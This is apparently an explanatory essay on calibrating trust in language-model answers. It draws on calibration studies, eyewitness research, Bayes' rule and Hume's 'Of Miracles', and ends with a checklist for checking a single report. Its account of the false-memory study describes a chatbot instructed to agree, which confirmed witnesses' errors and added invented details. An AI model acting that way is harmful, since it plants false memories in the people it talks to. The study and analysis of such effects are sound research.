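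On specialist questions, older models' confidence could barely differ between right and wrong answers. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 models averaged 76.1% confidence when right and 74.4% when wrong. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for confidence first, and for the answer in a separate prompt, reduced overconfidence and made models respond to difficulty more like people do.

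People can also revise their confidence after trying a task. To test this, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks. One task was to guess what 20 quick sketches depicted. Another was to answer 22 trivia questions by saying whether the true number was above or below a given one. Both groups estimated their scores before and after each task. They weren't told their results before the second estimate, so any improvement in their estimates had to come from doing the task.

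| Task | Who took it | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

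On average, Gemini recognized fewer than one of the 20 sketches, then estimated that it had recognized more than 14. A person who had failed nearly every sketch would presumably have noticed. Cash and colleagues suggest that people judge their performance using feelings such as how easily an answer came to mind, which chatbots presumably lack.

On the trivia questions, both Claude models' estimates improved after the task, while people's did not. This doesn't fit Carnegie Mellon University's news release about the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, according to which only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations. People did barely better than chance on these questions, and their confidence in individual answers distinguished right from wrong no better than guessing, with a type 2 area of 0.50. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.65. On the sketches, people scored 0.79 and ChatGPT-4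 scored 0.76, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore had no general advantage in judging their own answers, even over models that are now well out of date.

### Leading questions and second thoughts

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates depended on the verb used in the question, averaging about 41 miles per hour when the cars "smashed" into each other and about 32 when they "contacted" each other.

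Loftus also co-wrote *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which tested leading questions from a chatbot. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. The table shows how often people later reported the false details.

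| How people answered the misleading questions | False memories right away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that replied freely | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The freely replying chatbot misled people the most because it confirmed their mistakes and added details, such as that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces. But Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree, so the experiment shows that an agreeable interviewer can mislead witnesses, not how often ordinary chatbots do. Over the week, the gap between the people who used this chatbot and those who saw no misleading questions shrank from about 26 points to 16, because the memories of those who saw no misleading questions got worse.

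A chatbot can also mislead people without a leading question. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's answer to the same question. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but confidence rose by more. Overconfidence, initially about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points when people saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw its confidence. Nearly all of the change came from people who had been unsure of their own answers.

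Models also seem to be most suggestible about things they know little about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. It may give 60% confidence to 1980 and, in a separate query, 60% to 1990, because seeing a claim in the prompt makes the claim seem more likely. They tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by measuring its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its total confidence for a question should not exceed 100%, but it often did, and it was higher on average for questions the model got wrong.

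Their remedy is to divide the confidence in each answer by the total whenever the total is above 100%. Suppose a tester asks, in separate conversations, whether lightning killed 20, 27 or 43 people in the United States in 2025, and the model gives 60%, 60% and 30%. The total is 150%, so the corrected figures are 40%, 40% and 20%. Without the correction, 60% would have seemed like moderate support for whichever of the first two numbers the tester mentioned. The full method also discounts candidate answers that overlap and accounts for how often the model gives each answer without prompting.

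False statements in the prompt can make a model stop accepting facts it would otherwise accept. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 open-weight models 100 statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They then asked whether a real fact, such as Surat being in India, was true, false or neither. The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted without the invented ones. Statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, generally had less effect. The study did not test people, and someone who had just read 100 sentences about imaginary cities might also suspect that the questions were part of a game.

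A more familiar form of pressure is the question "Are you sure?" Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, measure a model's confidence by whether it keeps its answer when asked to reconsider, as well as by its stated confidence score. Persistence can help identify right answers even if the challenge makes the model less accurate overall. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the tester challenges every answer. The model abandons 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and 6 of the 12 wrong answers are changed to right ones. The number of right answers falls from 80 to 62, but 56 of the 64 answers the model kept are right, or 88%.

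A tester should challenge right and wrong answers equally and record each answer before and after the challenge. Challenging only the answers that look wrong would make a model that gives in to every challenge appear good at correcting itself. Models are bad at predicting whether they will give in, so asking them beforehand can't replace the test. The tester should use the challenge to decide which answers to check, not to get better answers. Longer reflection doesn't reliably correct errors either. Liu and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors while reviewing them.

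Lawyers face the same problem when a witness changes a story under hostile questioning, because the witness may have been wrong at first or may just want the questioning to stop. With a model, the tester can start a new conversation and ask the original question again without the earlier pressure, whereas a witness who has answered a leading question can't return to the memory as it was before.

### Where the error comes from

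A witness may misperceive an event, forget it or confuse its source. People in Chan and colleagues' experiment confused the source when they said a car had been in the video, though it had appeared only in a question. A model doesn't perceive events, so its errors start in the text or in what it retained from the text.

Language models and human witnesses can both fill a gap with something typical. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, gave a small model, Mistral 7B, a memory test that the psychologist Endel Tulving designed for people, and compared its answers with Tulving's published results. The model read a list of 48 words and then had to say whether other words had been on it. When each question included the list, the model made no mistakes. When the list came earlier in the conversation, it accepted 46% of the words that had been on the list and about the same share of those that hadn't.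 People tested after a delay accepted 71% of the listed words and 15% to 20% of the others.

When Chauvet gave the model a word from the list and asked for a matching word that it had read, it mostly replied with a common associate, whether or not that word was on the list. When asked for the first word, the second word and so on, it took its answers from some other list, and in one run it named only edible fruits. One small model from early 2024 is weak evidence of how well current models remember a conversation. This kind of error still matters, because an added detail is hard to spot when it is typical. If a model adds that a man killed by lightning was sheltering under a tree, the detail will sound right whether or not anyone reported it.

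A lawyer can test a witness's story by asking how the witness knows it. Others can check an answer like "I was across the street", while "my brother told me" reveals that the report is secondhand. A model usually can't identify which document it learned something from. If asked, it may make up a plausible source, just as models invent references. Steyvers and Peters also cite evidence that models are worse than people at separating their own beliefs from those of a speaker they are interpreting. A web search helps if the model supplies a link, but the link shows where the claim appears now rather than where the model learned it.

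Models' errors also spread differently from those of human witnesses. Sun and colleagues ran their questions through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five more times, and fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time. Many users who ask the same question may therefore get the same mistake. Different models can also share mistakes. In Cash and colleagues' trivia test, the questions that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others too, but not particularly hard for people. On the sketches, by contrast, people and ChatGPT-4 struggled with the same words.

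People's errors aren't fully independent either. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that two groups of students overestimated and underestimated largely the same causes of death. In another experiment, members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed people in town, made largely the same errors. But two bystanders see an event from different places and can contradict each other. If two people get the same figure for lightning deaths from the same model, their agreement adds almost no evidence.

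## Deciding how much weight to give a single report

Most people have to decide whether to believe a single answer without testing the model on hundreds of questions. For a rare event, the model's accuracy is not enough to decide this, because even a good source can report the event falsely more often than the event happens.

### A source that is right 99% of the time

Suppose an event occurs in 1 case out of 1,000, and a source says in each case whether it occurred. The source is right 99% of the time, both when the event occurred and when it didn't. In 100,000 cases, the typical results are:

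| | Source reports the event | Source reports no event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurred | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Event did not occur | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The source reports the event 1,098 times and is right 99 of those times, so the probability that any one report is correct is only about 9%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* states it in terms of odds:

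P(M | E) / P(not M | E) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | not M)]

Here M is the event and E is the report. The first ratio on the right is the odds of the event before the report, which come from the base rate. The second is how much more likely the report is if the event occurred than if it didn't. In the example, the odds after the report are 1/999 × 0.99/0.01, or about 1 to 10. The report is strong evidence, since it makes the event about 90 times as likely as before, but the event was so improbable to begin with that it still probably didn't occur.

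False alarms make a report of a rare event less reliable far more than misses do. If an event occurs in one of every 1,000 cases, a source that never misses it but has a 1% false-alarm rate is right in about 9% of its reports of the event. A source that misses half of the events but raises a false alarm only once in 100,000 cases is right in 98% of them. A reader therefore needs to know how often a model reports this kind of event when nothing happened, which an overall accuracy score doesn't show.

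### Hume and the winning ticket

The philosopher David Hume made a similar argument in his 1748 essay "Of Miracles", 15 years before Bayes' rule appeared in print. Hume argued that people learn from experience both how often witnesses are wrong and how the world usually works, and that a wise person weighs one against the other. Testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood "would be more miraculous" than the event itself. If someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the man did or that the person is lying or mistaken.

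*Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"* (Millican, 2024) applies Hume's argument to events that are merely improbable. The argument works well for a medical test with a yes-or-no result. If a condition affects one person in a million and the test is wrong 1 time in 1,000, only about 1 in 1,002 positive results is correct. A positive result is more likely to be right than wrong only if the condition's base rate is higher than the test's error rate of 1 in 1,000, as Hume's rule implies.

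But the rule fails for lotteries. In Millican's example, a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a careless newspaper clerk records the winning number correctly 99% of the time. The newspaper reports that ticket 718 won. The chance of an error (1%) is ten times the chance that 718 would win (0.1%), so Hume's rule tells the holder of the ticket not to believe it. Yet the report is 99% likely to be right:

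- The chance that 718 wins and the newspaper reports it is 0.1% × 99%, or 0.099%.
- The chance that another ticket wins and the newspaper reports 718 by mistake is 99.9% × 1% × 1/999, or 0.001%.

The factor of 1/999 is there because a mistake could have produced any of 999 wrong numbers, and only one of them is 718.

Richard Price, who prepared Bayes' essay for publication, used a newspaper example to argue against Hume in the 1760s. Earman reprints the argument in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine stories of uncommon events, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. A reader who rejected all nine because each event is rarer than a newspaper error would reject six true stories. The two-in-three figure is the share of printed stories that are true, so it already takes the base rate into account, and applying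 the base rate again would count it twice.

Price went too far in concluding that a witness's reliability carries over to any event, however improbable. Earman shows this with two cases that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace analyzed. In both, the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the witness is wrong one time in ten:

| | Lottery | Urn |
|---|---|---|
| What someone draws | One of 1,000 numbered tickets | One ball from 999 black and 1 white |
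| What the witness reports | "Number 79" | "White" |
| What an error produces | Any of 999 wrong numbers | "White" every time the ball is black |
| Probability that the report is right | 90% | 1 in 112 |

The conclusion about the lottery also depends on errors being spread evenly across the numbers. Price noticed that people would readily believe that number 1500 was drawn first in a lottery but would hesitate to believe it of number 1, although both are equally likely. Somebody inventing a result might well choose number 1. If a tenth of the clerk's mistakes in Millican's lottery produced number 1, a report that number 1 had won would be only about 50% likely to be right.

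Millican therefore revises Hume's rule. The event's probability has to exceed the chance of a false report of that particular event, rather than the source's general error rate. The revised rule can't be used to dismiss whole classes of reports in advance, because applying it requires finding out how such a false report could arise and how often it does.

### Which case a model's answer resembles

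How much weight a report deserves depends on how the user asks. "Did ticket 718 win?" has two possible answers, so it works like the urn. If a model wrongly says "yes" to 1% of losing tickets, a "yes" for 718 is about 9% likely to be right. "Which ticket won?" works like the lottery. If the model is right 99% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, the answer "718" is 99% likely to be right. A user can therefore check a surprising detail more reliably by leaving it out of the question and seeing whether the model supplies it.

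Even for open questions, though, a model's errors are seldom spread evenly and tend to fall on famous names, typical details and stock figures, which are the equivalent of Price's number 1. A model might give "1 in a million" as the risk of death by lightning because the phrase is common, so that answer deserves less trust than "1 in 17 million". An unusual figure can also be wrong, since a model may have copied it from an answer to a different question, as with the 1 in 1,222,000 odds of being struck.

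By the lottery argument, an answer is also no more credible than the model's accuracy on similar questions warrants. If a model gets 30% of obscure birthdays right, a birthday it supplies is about 30% likely to be correct, however exact the date. Its accuracy on easier questions would be misleading. In Millican's example, a newspaper reports a daily draw with four possible outcomes. It is correct 97% of the time, whatever the outcome, and its errors are split evenly among the other three. Its reports of the usual outcome are right 99.99% of the time, but its reports of an outcome that happens about once in 10,000 draws are right less than 1% of the time.

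### Rejecting a true surprise

A reader who applies base rates too strictly will reject true reports of unusual events. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of water freezing. The prince had lived only in a warm climate, and Hume says he reasoned "justly", even though the accounts were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that rejecting whatever lacks a precedent would also mean rejecting spectacular scientific discoveries.

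A language model without web search is in a similar position when someone asks about an event that happened after its knowledge cutoff. Early on January 3, 2026, the United States struck Venezuela and announced that it had captured President Nicolás Maduro and flown him out. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported this for the Associated Press, and Fortune's copy of their article is timestamped 8:35 a.m.

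A little before 9 a.m. on the morning of the US invasion of Venezuela, WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it, and also asked Perplexity, an AI search service, according to an extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Claude first said that it had no information about an invasion and that its knowledge ended in January 2025. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events, with links.

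Perplexity denied the capture too, and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. It described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which was true but didn't answer a question about that morning. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (2026), notes that Google's chatbot, like Claude, got the news right.

ChatGPT's denial gave no evidence about whether the raid had happened. The version that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Without a search, it had no information about the raid, so it would have denied it whether or not it had happened. The second ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

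The news reports, by contrast, were strong evidence. Suppose the chance that the United States captures a foreign president on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that a major news agency falsely reports such a capture that day is 1 in 10 million. (Both figures are invented.) Given the agency's report, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the capture happened, because a false report is much less likely than a capture.

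ChatGPT could search the web, so the old cutoff doesn't fully explain its error. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) concludes that the error came from the automated decision about whether to search. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a related explanation, saying the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud and devoted less computing to it.

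The correct answer on January 5 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because OpenAI had apparently corrected the error by the time Marcus tried ChatGPT, a couple of hours after reading about it. WIRED's test shows that a chatbot with web search can still answer from old data and sound certain. It doesn't show how often chatbots deny real events, because WIRED asked four products a single question, and those products have changed since.

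### Telling real news from invented news

A user could paste a surprising article into a chatbot and ask whether it is real. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested whether models can answer that question, using 195 sets of five financial news passages. Each set had one invented article and four genuine passages, all more recent than the models' training data. The models saw each passage on its own, with the date, and had to say whether it was fabricated.

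| Model | Invented articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

The middle column alone overstates how well the models detect invented news, because they treated almost anything new as suspect. About two out of three passages they flagged were genuine. On average, an invented article was only 2.1 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one. If 1 in 1,000 articles that a user reads is invented, a flag raises the probability that an article is invented to about 1 in 470.

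The absence of a flag was much stronger evidence than a flag. The models failed to flag 2.1% of the invented articles and 54.3% of the genuine passages, so going unflagged lowered an article's odds of being invented by a factor of about 26. This applies only to articles like those in the test, which were invented from start to finish. A genuine article with one altered number might go unflagged much more often.

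When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models identified it in 94% of the sets, compared with 20% for guessing. They could rank the passages by how suspicious they were but couldn't tell how many were fabricated. In the terms used for confidence, they had good discrimination but poor calibration. A user who wants to check one article could include several genuine ones from the same week and ask which is the least credible, though the model will pick one even if all of them are real.

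The models were much less likely to question an invented article when nobody asked them to look for fabrication. Zhang and Stadie also gave three of the models five passages, one of them the invented article, and had them make forecasts. In 95% of these forecasts, the model gave the invented event as the reason for its prediction, and only 6% of the explanations expressed doubt that the event had happened. A model that uses an article in its answer hasn't necessarily checked that the article is true.

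### Why five models are not five witnesses

Several independent witnesses can make even a very improbable event credible. If two independent sources, each right 99% of the time, report the 1-in-1,000 event, its probability is 91%, up from 9% with one source. With three, it is 99.9%. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, argued against Hume in 1838 that enough independent witnesses can always outweigh the improbability of a miracle. Earman explains that this argument works only if, once we know whether the event happened, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of another's.

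Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated what happens when witnesses may share a hidden fault. In their example, police show a suspect to several witnesses, and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a fair lineup, each witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased lineup, perhaps because the suspect stands out, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Their assumptions give these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

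| Witnesses, all in agreement | No biased lineups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |

If 1 lineup in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If 1 in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Ten honest witnesses to a fair lineup would almost never all agree, since each has only about an even chance of picking a guilty suspect, so perfect agreement suggests a problem with the lineup. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in an ancient Jewish rule under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had found guilty of a capital crime.

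Language models can make the same error because they learned from the same mistaken page. Suppose each model is right 99% of the time about the 1-in-1,000 event, but half of its false alarms come from an error in text that every model was trained on. If five models report the event, its probability is about 16%, and adding more models won't raise it, because they all repeat the shared error. If the five models' errors were independent, the event would be practically certain.

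The share of errors that models have in common is unknown and must vary by subject, but it is unlikely to be small. In Zou and Liu's study, the errors made by models from two companies were almost perfectly correlated. Agreement between models is therefore a poor reason to stop checking, though disagreement is more useful because it proves that at least one of them is wrong.

This matters most for events that have never happened, because there is no record to reveal a shared error. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came word for word from a survey of AI researchers:

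| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

If the models were 241 independent measurements of the risk, the standard error of their average would be only 0.3 percentage points. That figure measures how precisely the study estimated the models' average answer, not how close their answers are to the true risk.

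Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments. The survey and its published results may have been in the training data, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also use similar methods to shape how models answer. Models released since March 2026 agreed with each other more closely than older ones, although their average estimate was no higher. This could be because newer models share more of their training text.

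Kauk also discusses some evidence that the models weren't only repeating an average. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. If models are gaining some understanding of their own abilities, the newer estimates could be better grounded. But the same pattern could come from differences in training, and Kauk says the data don't show which explanation is right. One proposed test is to train models without the published estimates and see whether their answers change.

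For now, the 10% figure is better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of the risk itself. The models' agreement gives readers no reason to narrow the researchers' wide range of estimates, or to raise or lower their own.

### A checklist for one report

The order of these steps matters, because an early step can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Identify the kind of report. For a frequency, make sure the answer states the event, the population and the period, and ask again in another form to check for contradictions. If the model says it knows something, find out how often it is right on similar questions. If it describes its own behavior, look for a measured rate. The remaining steps are mainly for reports that a particular event did or didn't happen.

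2. Compare the date of the event with the model's knowledge cutoff. If the event is more recent and the model didn't search, disregard both "yes" and "no". Allow a few months on either side, because a model's answers near its cutoff can depend on the date it has been told. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that denied any record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.

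3. Estimate the base rate, then the chance of a false report. The base rate has to fit the claim. "Lightning killed someone in the United States this summer" is almost certain before anyone reports it, while "lightning killed my neighbor" is very improbable. Next, consider how a false report of this event could arise. A famous name, a round number or a detail from the user's own question is easy to produce by mistake. The model's confident tone shouldn't change the estimate much, because it lacks the safeguards that make a witness's first identification informative.

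4. Ask for a source and open it. Check that the page exists, that it makes the same claim, and that its date fits. Then look for where the page got its information, because ten websites that carry one agency's article are one source. If the model can't supply a source that holds up, treat its answer as a suggestion of what to look for.

5. Make one check that doesn't depend on the model or its source. The best check is one that would probably have come out differently if the report were false, such as an official register, a statement from someone directly involved, or a second news organization with its own reporter. A second chatbot doesn't qualify unless it leads to a new original source. If no such check is possible and a mistake would be costly, leave the question open.
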